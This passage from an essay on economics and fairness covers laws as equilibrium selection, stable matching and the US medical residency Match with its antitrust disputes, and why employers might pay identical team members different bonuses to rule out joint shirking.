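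Basu illustrates the point with a game for three players. Two citizens each choose whether to cooperate, and a third player can be thought of as an officer who decides whether to fine those who don't. The payoffs for the two citizens and the officer, in that order, are:

| | Officer doesn't fine | Officer fines |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| Only the second citizen cooperates | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
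| Neither cooperates | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

If neither citizen cooperates and the officer doesn't fine them, the game is in equilibrium because nobody gains by changing alone. A citizen who started to cooperate would have their payoff drop from 2 to 1, as would an officer who started to impose fines. The game is also in equilibrium if both citizens cooperate while the officer stands ready to fine them. A citizen who stopped cooperating would then drop from 7 to 6, and an officer who gave up fining would drop from 1 to 0.

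Announcing a law doesn't change any of these numbers, but it can move the three people from the first equilibrium to the second if it makes each of them expect the other two to move. Law is then a way to select an equilibrium, like the public coin on the pavement, so it can achieve only what was already an equilibrium without it.

This explains some of the evidence well. In India, where a Human Rights Watch report called child labour inspectors "notoriously corrupt", employers could expect to pay a bribe and keep employing children. Mexico's first reform gave employers little reason to expect anything to change, whereas the second came with inspections and news coverage of the penalties. In Bolivia, employers stopped hiring young children just as the law began to allow it, apparently because they expected more attention from inspectors.

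However, the Mexican results fit the usual theory equally well, because the second reform raised the penalties. Where officials routinely enforce new laws, it also makes little practical difference whether we say that a new fine changes the payoffs or that it changes expectations about officials. Basu's approach is most useful where officials can't be relied on. Even there, a government can't use it to predict which laws people will expect others to follow, although it can explain afterwards that a law worked because it changed expectations or failed because it didn't. Basu acknowledges that it remains a mystery why people focus on one equilibrium instead of another, and that the answer may lie in psychology and culture.

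Laws may also change what people want. Basu and Van credit the economist Albert Hirschman with suggesting that people might come to find child labour unacceptable after living under a ban for some time. Parents would then keep their children at home whatever they earned, so a slump that pushed the wage below 10 would no longer send the children back to work.

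## Matching doctors to hospitals when several matchings are stable

When children join the adults looking for work in Basu and Van's market, wages fall. Extra applicants can also hurt others in a market where pay stays the same, because they change who gets which job. New doctors in the United States enter such a market. To get a licence, they have to train on the job in a hospital as residents. A residency lasts three to seven years. After interviews, applicants rank the hospitals' training programmes and the programmes rank the applicants. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), a non-profit organisation, then runs an algorithm that decides who goes where. This system is called the Match, and its results bind both sides.

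### Stability as a kind of equilibrium

A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Such a pair would have a reason to make a private deal, so a clearing house that leaves such pairs apart tends to lose its users. Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, report that some regions of Britain's National Health Service tried algorithms that produced unstable matchings, and that most of these algorithms failed.

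Stability is stricter than Nash equilibrium. Suppose each doctor names one hospital, each hospital names one doctor, and they sign a contract only if they name each other. Take any matching in which everyone names their partner and those without a partner name nobody. No one can gain by changing alone, because anyone else they name won't name them back. Almost any matching is therefore a Nash equilibrium of this game, including very bad ones. A stable matching must also leave no doctor and hospital who would both gain by switching to each other. *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* (Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno, 2017) calls stability a useful equilibrium concept because it also predicts who pairs up in markets without a clearing house, such as online dating.

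### Deferred acceptance

In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed that a stable matching always exists and gave a procedure for finding one, called deferred acceptance. If each hospital has one post and the doctors apply, it works as follows:

1. Every doctor applies to their favourite hospital.
2. Each hospital holds on to the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, but doesn't hire anyone yet.
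3. Every rejected doctor applies to the next hospital on their list.
4. Each hospital compares its new applicants with the one it is holding, keeps the best and rejects the rest.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no rejected doctor has anywhere left to apply. The hospitals then hire the doctors they are holding.

The result is stable because hospitals wait before they commit. A doctor who would rather work at some other hospital must have applied there earlier, and that hospital must have rejected them for someone it liked better. Since then it can only have replaced its doctors with ones it prefers, so it still doesn't want the doctor it rejected.

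No other stable matching is better for any of the doctors. If one were, some hospital must have rejected a doctor whom it hires in another stable matching. The first time this happens, the hospital is holding a rival it prefers. No hospital that the rival could get in a stable matching has rejected them yet, so the rival likes this hospital at least as much as any of those. In the other matching, the hospital and the rival would then prefer each other to their partners, so that matching can't be stable.

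If hospitals make the offers and each doctor holds on to the best one, the result is the stable matching that is best for every hospital and worst for every doctor.

### Two doctors and two hospitals

In the smallest market where this matters, the two sides want opposite things:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| Doctor 2 | Hospital B | Hospital A |
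| Hospital A | Doctor 2 | Doctor 1 |
| Hospital B | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |

If the doctors apply, doctor 1 goes to A and doctor 2 to B. Each hospital has only one applicant, so the procedure ends at once. Both doctors get their first choice and both hospitals their second. If the hospitals make the offers, doctor 2 goes to A and doctor 1 to B, and both hospitals get their first choice. Both matchings are stable because anyone who wants to switch would need a partner who already has their own first choice.

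Both matchings are also efficient, and both rule out one kind of unfairness, in which a doctor misses out on a post that goes to someone the hospital ranks lower. How much this matters depends on how the hospitals rank people. If a hospital puts women at the bottom of its list out of prejudice, a stable matching will follow that ranking too.

Stability gives no reason to prefer one of the two matchings. If the hospitals' matching is unfair because one side gets everything it wants, so is the doctors' matching, just as the same complaint applied to both customs on the pavement. Neither is blatantly unfair in Fish and Stark's sense if everyone would rather have their second choice than nothing. There is still a good case for favouring the doctors, because a residency takes up years of a person's life, while a hospital with dozens of posts loses little if it gets its second choice for one of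 them. But this argument rests on facts about doctors and hospitals, not on stability, and someone could reply that patients benefit when hospitals get the doctors they want.

### A compromise between the two sides

In larger markets there may be something in between. Take three doctors and three hospitals with these preferences, from best to worst:

| Doctors | Hospitals |
|---|---|
| 1: A, B, C | A: 2, 3, 1 |
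| 2: B, C, A | B: 3, 1, 2 |
| 3: C, A, B | C: 1, 2, 3 |

This market has exactly three stable matchings. In one, every doctor gets their first choice and every hospital gets its third. In another, every doctor gets their third choice and every hospital gets its first. The median stable matching lies between these two and gives everyone their second choice.

More generally, one can list the hospital each doctor gets in every stable matching, sort each list by that doctor's preferences, and give each doctor the middle entry. In simple markets with an odd number of stable matchings, this always produces a stable matching, although it might have seemed possible for two doctors to get the same hospital. Each hospital also gets the middle entry on its own list of doctors.

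This compromise isn't available in the market with two doctors, which has only two stable matchings, so the most one can do is toss a coin. The median also depends on the number of stable matchings on either side of it, not on how much anyone cares about the differences between them. It can be hard to find because the number of stable matchings can rise very fast as the market grows. Fifty separate copies of the two-doctor market contain only 100 doctors but have 2⁵⁰ stable matchings, more than a thousand trillion.

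The median matching also gives people a reason to lie. If doctor 1 falsely lists only hospital A as acceptable, the only stable matching left gives all three doctors their first choice, so doctor 1 gets A instead of B. When the doctors apply under deferred acceptance, no doctor can gain by submitting a false list.

### A third doctor

Now return to the two hospitals and add doctor 3, who prefers A to B. Hospital A ranks doctor 3 between doctors 2 and 1, and B ranks doctor 3 last. Suppose the doctors apply, which used to give them their first choices:

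1. Doctors 1 and 3 apply to A, and doctor 2 applies to B. A keeps doctor 3 and rejects doctor 1.
2. Doctor 1 applies to B, which prefers doctor 1 and rejects doctor 2.
3. Doctor 2 applies to A, which prefers doctor 2 and rejects doctor 3.
4. Doctor 3 applies to B, which is happy with doctor 1 and rejects doctor 3.

Doctor 2 ends up at A, doctor 1 at B, and doctor 3 without a post. This is the hospitals' favourite matching, and the procedure that is best for doctors also leads to it, so it is the only stable matching. Although doctor 3 gets no post, their participation prevents the other two from getting their first choices.

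The doctors' old matching would still be a Nash equilibrium of the game in which everyone names a partner, but it is no longer stable. Hospital A's outside option has improved, because A prefers doctor 3 to doctor 1 and doctor 3 would rather work at A than nowhere. Keeping the old matching would also be unfair to doctor 3, who could complain that A had hired someone it liked less.

Changing who makes the offers can't help doctor 3 either because, as Roth and Peranson explain, the same applicants go without a post in every stable matching of a simple market. An additional post would help. If A can hire two doctors, one stable matching sends doctors 1 and 3 to A and doctor 2 to B, giving all three their first choice. In another, A hires doctors 2 and 3 and B hires doctor 1. With enough posts, who makes the offers can again affect which doctors get their first choice.

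### The dispute over who makes the offers

Before the Match began in the early 1950s, hospitals competed for students with offers that were often made long before graduation and expired within days or even hours. The Match ended this, but by the 1990s medical schools' advisers were reporting that many students thought it didn't serve their interests, according to Roth and Peranson's *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*. The algorithm worked mainly by having programmes make offers. In 1995 critics argued in the journal *Academic Medicine* and elsewhere that this favoured hospitals, and student groups called for a new algorithm or more accurate advice to applicants.

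Theory supported the critics. The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3* (2020), a physician's history of the dispute, examines an invented example in the NRMP's own 1979 directory and finds that many of the students in it would have done better if students had made the proposals. It also explains how students could gain by shortening their lists when hospitals made the offers. Suppose the two hospitals make the offers in the two-doctor market, and doctor 1 lists only A. B's offer to doctor 1 fails, so B turns to doctor 2, who accepts and drops A. A then turns to doctor 1, who gets their first choice. This trick is risky, because if doctor 3 is also in the market, A will turn to doctor 3 instead and doctor 1 will have no post.

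The NRMP asked the economist Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson, whose company ran matching systems, to design an algorithm in which applicants make the proposals. Unlike in the textbook model, about 4 per cent of applicants took part as couples who wanted two related posts, and around a tenth needed a first-year post to go with a later one. With these complications, a stable matching may not exist, and even if one does, there may be none that is best for all applicants.

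Roth and Peranson ran both algorithms on the lists that applicants and programmes had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Fewer than one applicant in 1,000 would have received a different match, or at most about 20 people a year in a match of 20,000. Most of them, though not all, would have done better when applicants made the proposals. The choice of algorithm affected about 0.5 per cent of programmes, usually by changing one doctor. The NRMP's board voted for the new algorithm in May 1997, and it came into use the following year.

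Roth and Peranson also tested whether the difference looked small only because applicants had already adjusted their lists to the old algorithm. They simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. When 10,000 or more applicants each ranked 15 posts at random, fewer than one in 1,000 again got different results from the two procedures. With about 100 posts and lists of no more than ten, the figure was about 2 per cent. In a large market, people can interview for only a small share of the posts, which leaves little room for different stable matchings. Agreement about which hospitals and applicants are best leaves even less room, and if everyone agrees completely, there is only one stable matching.

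The old procedure therefore did favour the hospitals, as the students believed, but this does not explain why many students were unhappy with their results. The redesign was still worth making because it removed a reason for distrust and left the hospitals only slightly worse off.

### One extra applicant among a thousand

Doctor 3 changed the outcome for everyone in a market with only two posts. Ashlagi and colleagues found that one person can have nearly the same effect in a market with thousands. They study men and women who rank all possible partners at random, but we can think of the two sides as doctors and posts.

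With 1,000 doctors and 1,000 posts, almost everyone has several possible partners across the different stable matchings. Doctors get about their 7th choice on average in the stable matching that is best for them, and about their 145th in the one that is worst. The first number is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, and the second is 1,000 divided by 6.9. With 1,001 doctors, nearly all of this range disappears. Hospitals get about their 7th choice and doctors who find a post get about their 145th, whoever makes the offers. With 1,001 posts and 1,000 doctors, doctors get about their 7th choice and hospitals that fill their post get about their 145th.

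Ashlagi and colleagues compare this to a market with 100 sellers and 100 buyers who each value the good at 1, where any price from 0 to 1 is possible. Adding one seller drives the price to 0, because every buyer can turn to the leftover seller. In the matching market, an unmatched doctor is a useful alternative only to the few hospitals that rank them highly. But those hospitals then reject another doctor, who applies elsewhere and displaces someone else, so the effect spreads through the market as it did from A to B and back.

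A larger imbalance widens the gap. With 1,100 doctors for 1,000 posts, the paper's formula predicts that, on average, hospitals get roughly their 3rd choice and hired doctors get about their 275th at best.

However, real applicants don't rank a thousand hospitals. *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?* (Kanoria, Min and Qian, 2020) shows that the advantage of being on the smaller side nearly disappears when lists are short. With 1,000 people on each side, the advantage appears only if each person ranks more than about 48 partners, and with 50,000 on each side, the threshold is about 117. With shorter lists, the average rank of people's partners on both sides is roughly the square root of the list's length, so about the 4th choice on a list of 16. Some doctors and posts would then go unmatched even if the two sides were equal in size, because their lists run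 out, so one more doctor makes little difference.

Kanoria and colleagues also tested this on data from high school admissions in a large US city, with nearly 75,000 applicants for 73,000 places. As they removed or duplicated up to 20,000 students, the share who got one of their top choices changed only gradually. So a single extra applicant probably doesn't change the residency match dramatically. Short lists and similar preferences better explain why it has so few stable matchings.

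### The complaint about pay

When nearly all stable matchings are the same, choosing among them can do little for doctors who are unhappy with their jobs, and even less about their pay. If hospitals A and B both pay $65,000, doctors 1 and 2 earn that much in either matching.

In May 2002, three doctors brought a class action against the NRMP, the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), teaching hospitals and others. In *Jung v. AAMC*, they argued that the Match was part of an unlawful agreement to replace competition for residents and hold down their pay. First-year residents then earned an average of about $35,700 a year, or about $10 an hour. In February 2004, a federal judge in Washington let most of the case go ahead.

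Two months later, Congress added a section about the Match to a law on pension funding. Under the section, quoted in *Should One Have (Anti)Trust in the National Residency Matching Program*, running or taking part in a residency matching programme does not violate antitrust law, and plaintiffs can't use such participation as evidence in federal antitrust cases. The section doesn't allow hospitals to agree on residents' pay, but it makes such an agreement harder to prove if the evidence involves the Match. In August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2004) dismissed the case because of the new law, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2006, according to Horty Springer's *Jung v. Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls* (2006).

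The dispute returned in 2025, when Representative Victoria Spartz introduced a bill in April to repeal the exemption and a House subcommittee held a hearing in May. In *Medical Mis-Match* (2026), a report published in March, House Judiciary Committee staff called the Match a monopoly and asked Congress to consider repeal. Senator Mike Lee introduced a Senate version of the bill the next month. According to his office's *Lee Introduces Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act* (2026), it would leave the Match in place and only expose it to lawsuits. In June 2026, PolicySoup's bill tracker still listed the House bill as in committee, under *Restoring Rights of Medical Residents Act*.

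The committee's staff point out that residents earned an average of $66,712 in 2024, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants earned about twice as much. They also think residents' pay is suspiciously uniform. More than 95 per cent of hospitals pay all their new residents the same, and only about $9,000 separates the 25th percentile of first-year pay from the 75th. They cite a claim that almost half of residents work more than the permitted 80 hours a week and falsify their time sheets.

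### The NRMP's reply

In an open letter, the NRMP (2025) answered that it doesn't set pay or stop anyone from negotiating. It attributed low pay mainly to the government, which funds much of residency training, and to a surplus of applicants. Dotson and Curtin (2026), a residency director and the NRMP's chief operating officer, make a similar case in *Politicization of Graduate Medical Education*. They write that evidence has discredited the link between the Match and low pay, and cite a 2003 comparison of medical specialties with and without a match.

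That comparison is weaker than they suggest. It looked at fellowships, the training that some doctors do after residency. The House report quotes the American Medical Association as saying that pay depends on the year of training, not the specialty. If a hospital has one pay scale for all its trainees, fellows in specialties with and without a match will earn the same even if the Match holds down the whole scale.

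The two sides also address different points about negotiation. An applicant may ask a hospital for more money before the Match, but has little leverage without an outside option. No other hospital can make a binding offer at that stage, and an applicant who refuses the assigned post after the Match can be barred from later matches for one to three years, or permanently.

Letting doctors collect rival offers would not necessarily raise their pay. Suppose doctor 2 is worth $10,000 a year more to hospital A than doctor 3, who has no post. A will pay doctor 2 at most $10,000 more than doctor 3 would accept. If doctor 3 won't work for less than $65,000, doctor 2 could get up to $75,000. But if doctor 3 would take $50,000, doctor 2 could get no more than $60,000, which is less than both hospitals pay now. Many applicants might accept very low pay, since nobody can get a medical licence without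 a residency and fully qualified physicians earned an average of $374,000 in 2024. Competition would probably help the most sought-after applicants, but it could hurt the rest. Still, the NRMP overstates the evidence when it claims that all of it shows repeal would not raise salaries.

The House report's least convincing claim is that the Match is to blame for the shortage of doctors. In 2025, 52,498 people registered for 43,237 posts, and more than 9,000 went without. But 99.4 per cent of the posts were filled, so almost as many people would have missed out under any other system. Senator Lee's office also says that about a fifth of US medical graduates fail to find a residency each year, which is hard to reconcile with the NRMP's figure of about 98 per cent of final-year students at US medical schools finding a post in 2025.

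Adding posts would help applicants more than changing how existing ones are allocated. It would directly help people in doctor 3's position, and help others by leaving hospitals with fewer alternatives. The number of posts has roughly doubled since the *Jung* lawsuit, to 44,344 in 2026, according to NRMP's *CEO Message 2025-2026* (2026). But the number of applicants has grown about as fast over the past five years, and Congress has capped Medicare's funding for residencies since 1997. Residents have also begun to form unions, which let them bargain over pay and hours after the Match assigns them to a hospital.

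A new legal dispute has started over the stage before the Match. Roth (2026), in *Congestion (and lawsuits) in applications for medical residency*, explains that electronic forms have made applying so easy that programmes now struggle with the number of applications and interviews. One doctor is suing the AAMC, claiming that its application service is a monopoly that overcharges applicants. The 1950s reform dealt with hospitals that rushed students into accepting offers. The algorithm still does this well, but it can run only after applicants and programmes have decided whom to rank.

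## Paying identical workers unequally so that shirking is no longer an equilibrium

The economist Eyal Winter showed in 2004 that an employer who wants to be sure that a team will work may have to pay identical people different amounts. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024), a set of lecture slides with the same title as the original article, sets out the argument. Few people would defend paying two equally good medical residents differently, and nearly all US hospitals pay their new residents the same. In the earlier cases, some people did badly because of the equilibrium they were in. Here an employer changes the game to get rid of a bad equilibrium, and the unequal treatment is part of the change.

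### Two workers and one bid

Suppose two people prepare a bid for a contract, and each writes half of it. Each person dislikes the effort of working properly as much as losing 1 unit of pay. A half written properly is always good enough, while a half written carelessly is good enough with probability 0.5. The bid wins only if both halves are good enough, so it wins with probability 1 if both people work properly, 0.5 if one does and 0.25 if neither does. The employer can't see who worked properly and can only promise each person a bonus if the bid wins.

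If your colleague works, working raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 1. A bonus of b is then worth an extra 0.5b to you, which covers the effort if b is at least 2. If your colleague shirks, working raises the chance only from 0.25 to 0.5, so b has to be at least 4. (At exactly 2 or 4 a person is indifferent, so the employer should add a penny to each bonus below.)

| Bonuses | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 4 |
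|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs if both work | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Payoffs if both shirk | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Is joint work an equilibrium? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is joint shirking an equilibrium? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Total bonuses if the bid wins | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

With bonuses of 2 each, both people prefer joint work to joint shirking. But if each expects the other to shirk, neither will work, because someone who works alone gets 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, compared with 0.5 from shirking.

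Raising one bonus to 4 removes this equilibrium. The person who gets 4 will work whatever the other does, much as the largest hiring subsidy in the experiment on stereotypes made hiring worthwhile even if nobody trained. The other person can predict this and will then work for 2. If the employer insists on equal bonuses, both have to be 4, because at anything lower two people who each expect the other to shirk will both shirk, so unequal pay saves the employer 2.

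### A good equilibrium that is possible and one that is certain

Paying each worker a bonus of 2 makes joint work an equilibrium, and paying one worker 4 and the other 2 makes it the only equilibrium. Economists call the second result unique implementation. Whether the extra 2 is worth paying depends on how likely the team is to settle on joint work without it.

Suppose winning the bid is worth 20 to the employer. With bonuses of 2 each, the employer expects a profit of 16 if both people work and 4 if both shirk. With bonuses of 4 and 2, the employer gets 14 for certain. The smaller bonuses give a higher expected profit only if the chance that both people work is above five-sixths. Paying 3 each costs the same as paying 4 and 2 when the bid wins, but the employer expects only 3.5 if both people shirk, so an employer who cares only about profit has no reason to choose it.

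Still, a bonus of 3 each may be nearly as safe in practice. If you think your colleague will work with probability q, you will work for a bonus of b as long as q is at least 4/b − 1. At a bonus of 2 you have to be certain your colleague will work, but at 3 you only have to believe there is a one-in-three chance. Most teams could probably manage that. Unique implementation is a demanding standard because it protects the employer even when workers have no confidence in each other, and unequal pay is needed only for this last bit of protection.

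### Why increasing returns matter

Winter's result holds for teams of any size in which each person's effort makes the others' effort more valuable. The employer pays one person enough to work even if nobody else does, a second person enough to work if the first does, and so on. With three people and the same probabilities, the bonuses are 8, 4 and 2, totaling 14. Equal bonuses would have to total 24 to guarantee that everyone works. With ten people, the bonuses would range from 1,024 down to 2, which no real employer would offer, though they would be less extreme if the chance of success depended less sharply on each person's effort.

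Winter proves that the cheapest schemes pay everyone a different amount if and only if the technology has increasing returns, meaning that each additional person who works raises the chance of success by more than the one before. In the example, the first person adds 0.25 and the second adds 0.5.

The problem disappears when returns are diminishing. Suppose the bid wins with probability 0.25, 0.75 or 1 when none, one or both of the people work. Working then raises the chance of winning by less if the other person also works, so each needs a bonus of 4 to work alongside a colleague but only 2 to work alone. The employer has to offer each of them 4 to get both to work, and with that bonus both will work whatever they expect of each other.

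The differences in pay have almost nothing to do with merit. If three people's effort costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the cheapest scheme pays them 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. The first person finds the work easier than the third by only one part in 50,000, but someone looking at the payroll might conclude that the first was four times as valuable.

### Do unequal bonuses help real teams?

In *Treating Equals Unequally*, Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2010) ran experiments on how reward schemes and production technologies affect team members' effort. They found that unequal rewards can raise productivity by making coordination easier, but that the effect depends strongly on the exact shape of the production function. This broadly fits Winter's theory, in which unequal rewards should help only where one person's effort makes another's more worthwhile. An employer who doesn't know how the team's efforts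 combine could therefore pay workers unequally and cause resentment without raising productivity.

Resentment is a problem for the theory because the person with the lower bonus is only just willing to work. If both people work, this person gets 1 and the colleague gets 3. If the lower-paid person shirks, they still get 1 on average, but the colleague's average falls to 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, which closes the gap. Even a slight dislike of being behind will therefore make the lower-paid person shirk unless the employer raises their bonus above 2. Many people in the Istanbul coordination experiment gave up money for this sort of reason. The results of Goerg and colleagues suggest that resentment doesn't always cancel the benefit, but the saving of 2 in the example is probably too optimistic.

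### Ways to rule out shirking with equal pay

The simplest other way for an employer to change this game is to let the two workers talk. Winter shows that equal bonuses of 2 are enough if workers can change their behaviour together as well as one at a time. If both expect to shirk and get 0.5 each, they can agree to work and get 1 each, and neither then gains by breaking the agreement.

The employer could also have them work one after the other, with the second person seeing what the first has done. Winter notes that this makes it cheaper to guarantee effort, and in the example it also makes equal pay sufficient. If each is offered a bonus of 2 (plus the penny), the second person will work if the first has worked and shirk otherwise. The first person therefore gets 1 by working and 0.5 by shirking. Joint work is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, at a total cost of 4. The cheapest sequential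 scheme pays the first person only 4/3, because the second person will shirk if the first does.

If one person can write the whole bid, the employer needs to pay only 2⅔, since working on both halves raises the chance of winning from 0.25 to 1 at a cost of 2. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, considers a firm that chooses its production technology and bonuses together, and finds that the best combination doesn't discriminate between identical workers.

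None of these changes is always possible, because people may have to do their parts at the same time, in different places, or in ways that colleagues can't judge. But an employer who could have arranged a meeting can't reasonably tell the lower-paid worker that unequal pay was necessary.

### Keeping bonuses secret

Winter's argument assumes that every worker knows the others' bonuses. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020) show in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* that an employer who makes private offers can guarantee effort for less money, and that identical workers then receive nearly identical bonuses.

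A small version of their scheme works as follows. The employer picks one of three pairs of bonuses at random and tells each person only their own:

| | Ann's bonus | Ben's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 4 | 2⅔ |
| Second pair | 2⅔ | 2⅔ |
| Third pair | 2⅔ | 2 |

If Ann's bonus is 4, she works whatever Ben does. If Ben's is 2⅔, there is an even chance that Ann's is 4, so the probability that she works is at least one-half. By the formula above, that is just enough for someone with a bonus of 2⅔ to work, so Ben works. If Ann's bonus is 2⅔, there is an even chance that Ben's is too, so she also works. If Ben's bonus is 2, he knows that Ann has 2⅔ and will work, so he works as well. The expected total of the two bonuses is about 5.56, compared with 6 when the bonuses are public.

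Halac and colleagues then make the chain longer. The employer draws a number from 1 to m, gives it to one of the two people at random, and gives the other person the next number up. The bonus is 4 for number 1, 2 for number m + 1, and 2⅔ for every number in between. The employer tells neither person whether their number is the lower or the higher. The two bonuses are equal 80 per cent of the time when m = 10 and 98 per cent of the time when m = 100. As m grows, the expected total falls towards 5.33.

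Equal treatment costs the employer less here because extra confidence that a colleague will work reduces the required bonus most for workers who have little confidence to begin with. Raising a worker's confidence from zero to 50% lowers the bonus they need from 4 to 2⅔, while raising it from 50% to 100% lowers the bonus only to 2. The employer therefore spends least by dividing the available confidence evenly among the workers.

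Private offers also handle small differences between workers better than Winter's scheme does, because bonuses change gradually as the workers' costs of effort diverge. Nearly identical workers therefore get nearly identical pay.

Compared with public bonuses of 4 and 2, the lower-paid worker gains two-thirds, the higher-paid one loses 1⅓, and the employer saves the remaining two-thirds. So private contracts restore equal pay, or nearly so. But this pay rules out joint shirking only while the workers can't be sure that it is equal. If the employer publicly announced that both would get 2⅔, joint shirking would again be an equilibrium, because each worker would get about 0.67 if both shirked and only 0.33 by working alone.

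For this reason the scheme fails if workers can show each other their contracts. Someone with a bonus of 4 wants their colleague to work, so they have a reason to show their contract. Workers can then infer that a colleague who doesn't show one probably lacks the bonus, which removes the uncertainty that kept everybody working. Halac and colleagues prove that with voluntary, verifiable disclosure the employer can do no better than with public contracts, and suggest that this helps to explain why many US employers forbid staff to discuss their pay.

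Halac and colleagues suggest that transparency rules could be counterproductive as a remedy for discrimination. This is right within the model, but a ban on discussing pay also protects an employer who pays women less for no reason, and a worker who can't compare contracts can't tell which kind of employer they have. The scheme also requires workers to do a lot of reasoning. With m = 100, someone with number 60 is supposed to work because someone with number 59 would, and so on down to number 1. Few people would follow a chain that long to its end, and the shorter chains they might follow leave more inequality.

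### A contract that is fair or unfair depending on the equilibrium

Other researchers start with a definition of fairness and ask what it costs the employer. Chen, Castiglioni and Li (2025), in *Fair Team Contracts*, use a definition based on envy. A contract is fair if no team member would gain by swapping shares of the reward with another member, when everyone can decide again whether to work after the swap.

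Winter's bonuses of 4 and 2 fail this test because, after a swap, both people still work and the one who used to get 2 is better off. Equal bonuses, such as 2 each, always pass because swapping them changes nothing. So a contract under which both people might shirk and get a payoff of 0.5 each passes the test, while one that guarantees the worse-paid person a payoff of 1 fails.

The test also runs into trouble when the swap leads to a game with several equilibria, as Chen and colleagues show with an example. Four workers get 35, 27, 28 and 10 per cent of what their project produces. It produces 14 if all four work, 12 if only workers 1 and 2 do, and 13 if only workers 3 and 4 do. Under the original contract, everyone working is an equilibrium. If workers 2 and 3 swap shares, there are three equilibria:

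| | Worker 2's payoff | Worker 3's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Original shares, everyone works | 3.53 | 3.42 |
| After the swap, only 1 and 2 work | 3.11 | 3.24 |
| After the swap, only 3 and 4 work | 3.64 | 3.01 |
| After the swap, everyone works | 3.67 | 3.28 |

If only workers 1 and 2 would work after the swap, neither worker 2 nor worker 3 would gain from it, and the contract is fair. In the other two equilibria, worker 2 would gain and so has grounds to envy worker 3. The shares are the same in every case, so the verdict depends on how four people would act after a swap that never happens.

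Chen and colleagues call a contract fair if, after each swap, there is at least one equilibrium in which neither person has reason to envy the other. This is generous to the employer, since worker 2's complaint is correct in two cases out of three. For future work they suggest assuming whichever equilibrium is best, or worst, for the employer's revenue. That wouldn't settle their example, because the four shares add up to 100 per cent and the employer earns nothing in any equilibrium. A stricter rule would require the contract to pass in every equilibrium, which would at least prevent anyone from defending it by choosing a convenient one.

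Most of their results avoid the difficulty by assuming diminishing returns, which leaves only one equilibrium after a swap. Even then, the test permits some odd contracts. In one example, two people have the same cost of effort, but one adds twice as much to the chance of success as the other. The more productive person is easier to motivate, so the most profitable contract gives that person 10 per cent of the reward and the other person 20 per cent. The most profitable fair contract raises the more productive person's share only to about 13 per cent. It lowers the employer's profit from 0.525 to 0.5, whereas equal pay would lower it to 0.45.

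### What equal pay costs

In *Equal-Pay Contracts*, Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026) measure the cost of equal pay as the ratio between the highest profit an employer can make with any contract and the highest profit with equal pay. In the worst case, this ratio grows without limit as the team size n increases, but very slowly, in proportion to log n / log log n.

Ding, Li and Sun (2026) find the exact worst case for two workers in *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts*. If the higher payment may be at most β times the lower one, the employer's maximum profit without this limit is at most 1 + 1/√(β + 1) times its profit with the limit. With equal pay (β = 1), this ratio is about 1.71, so the employer always keeps at least about 59 per cent of the maximum profit. If one worker may get three times as much as the other, the employer keeps at least two-thirds. Ding and colleagues cite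 the Mondragon co-operatives in Spain, which limit the ratio between top and bottom pay to between 3 and 9, and the British wholesaler Suma, which pays everyone the same.

Both studies measure profit at the equilibrium the employer hopes for, and all the costs of equal pay they find come from differences between workers. In the bid example, equal pay costs nothing by this measure, because 2 each is the cheapest way to make joint work an equilibrium. But an employer who also has to rule out joint shirking pays 8 instead of 6, so if winning is worth 20, profit falls from 14 to 12. The studies' figures therefore don't measure how much equal pay would cost a team with increasing returns.

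Equal pay may also leave people envious if their tasks differ. Castiglioni, Chen and Li (2025), in *Algorithmic Fair Contracts*, give the example of a long trip or a risky delivery, which can be much less attractive than another job with the same posted payment. They also find that removing all envy can cost an employer an arbitrarily large share of profit, even with two workers and a single task.

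### What to tell the worker who gets less

Suppose the person with the bonus of 2 asks why their equally good colleague gets 4. The employer can reply that the colleague's bonus takes nothing away from them. They get 1, the same as if both people had bonuses of 2 and worked, and twice what they would get if both shirked. The higher bonus also benefits them because it makes their colleague reliable.

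This is a reasonable answer to someone who would otherwise get 2, but the worker can point out that bonuses of 4 each would rule out shirking just as well. Whether this is a good reply depends on what the bid is worth. Take an employer who wants a guarantee and therefore judges every scheme by its worst equilibrium:

| Employer's profit | Bid worth 20 | Bid worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses of 4 and 2 | 14 | 4 |
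| Bonuses of 4 and 4 | 12 | 2 |
| No bonuses, nobody works | 5 | 2.5 |

If the bid is worth 20 and the law requires equal pay, this employer will pay 4 each, and the lower-paid worker's payoff will rise from 1 to 3. The only advantage of unequal bonuses is then that they save the employer 2. If the bid is worth 10, the employer will respond to the same law by offering no bonuses, and both workers will get nothing. Unequal bonuses then benefit even the lower-paid worker, which is the sort of justification Rawls would accept. This justification holds when the bid is worth between 8 and about 10.7. The employer has an obvious interest in claiming that the bid is in this range, and the worker can't easily check the claim.

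The worker may also ask, "Why my colleague and not me?" With identical workers there is no good answer, because Winter's scheme costs the same whoever gets the higher bonus. An employer could always give it to a man, or to a friend, at no extra cost. A public coin toss removes this complaint. Before the toss, each worker expects a payoff of 2, the same as with bonuses of 3 each, and the scheme still rules out joint shirking. If the two workers' costs differ by one part in 100,000, choosing at random adds only about 0.00001 to the employer's average cost.

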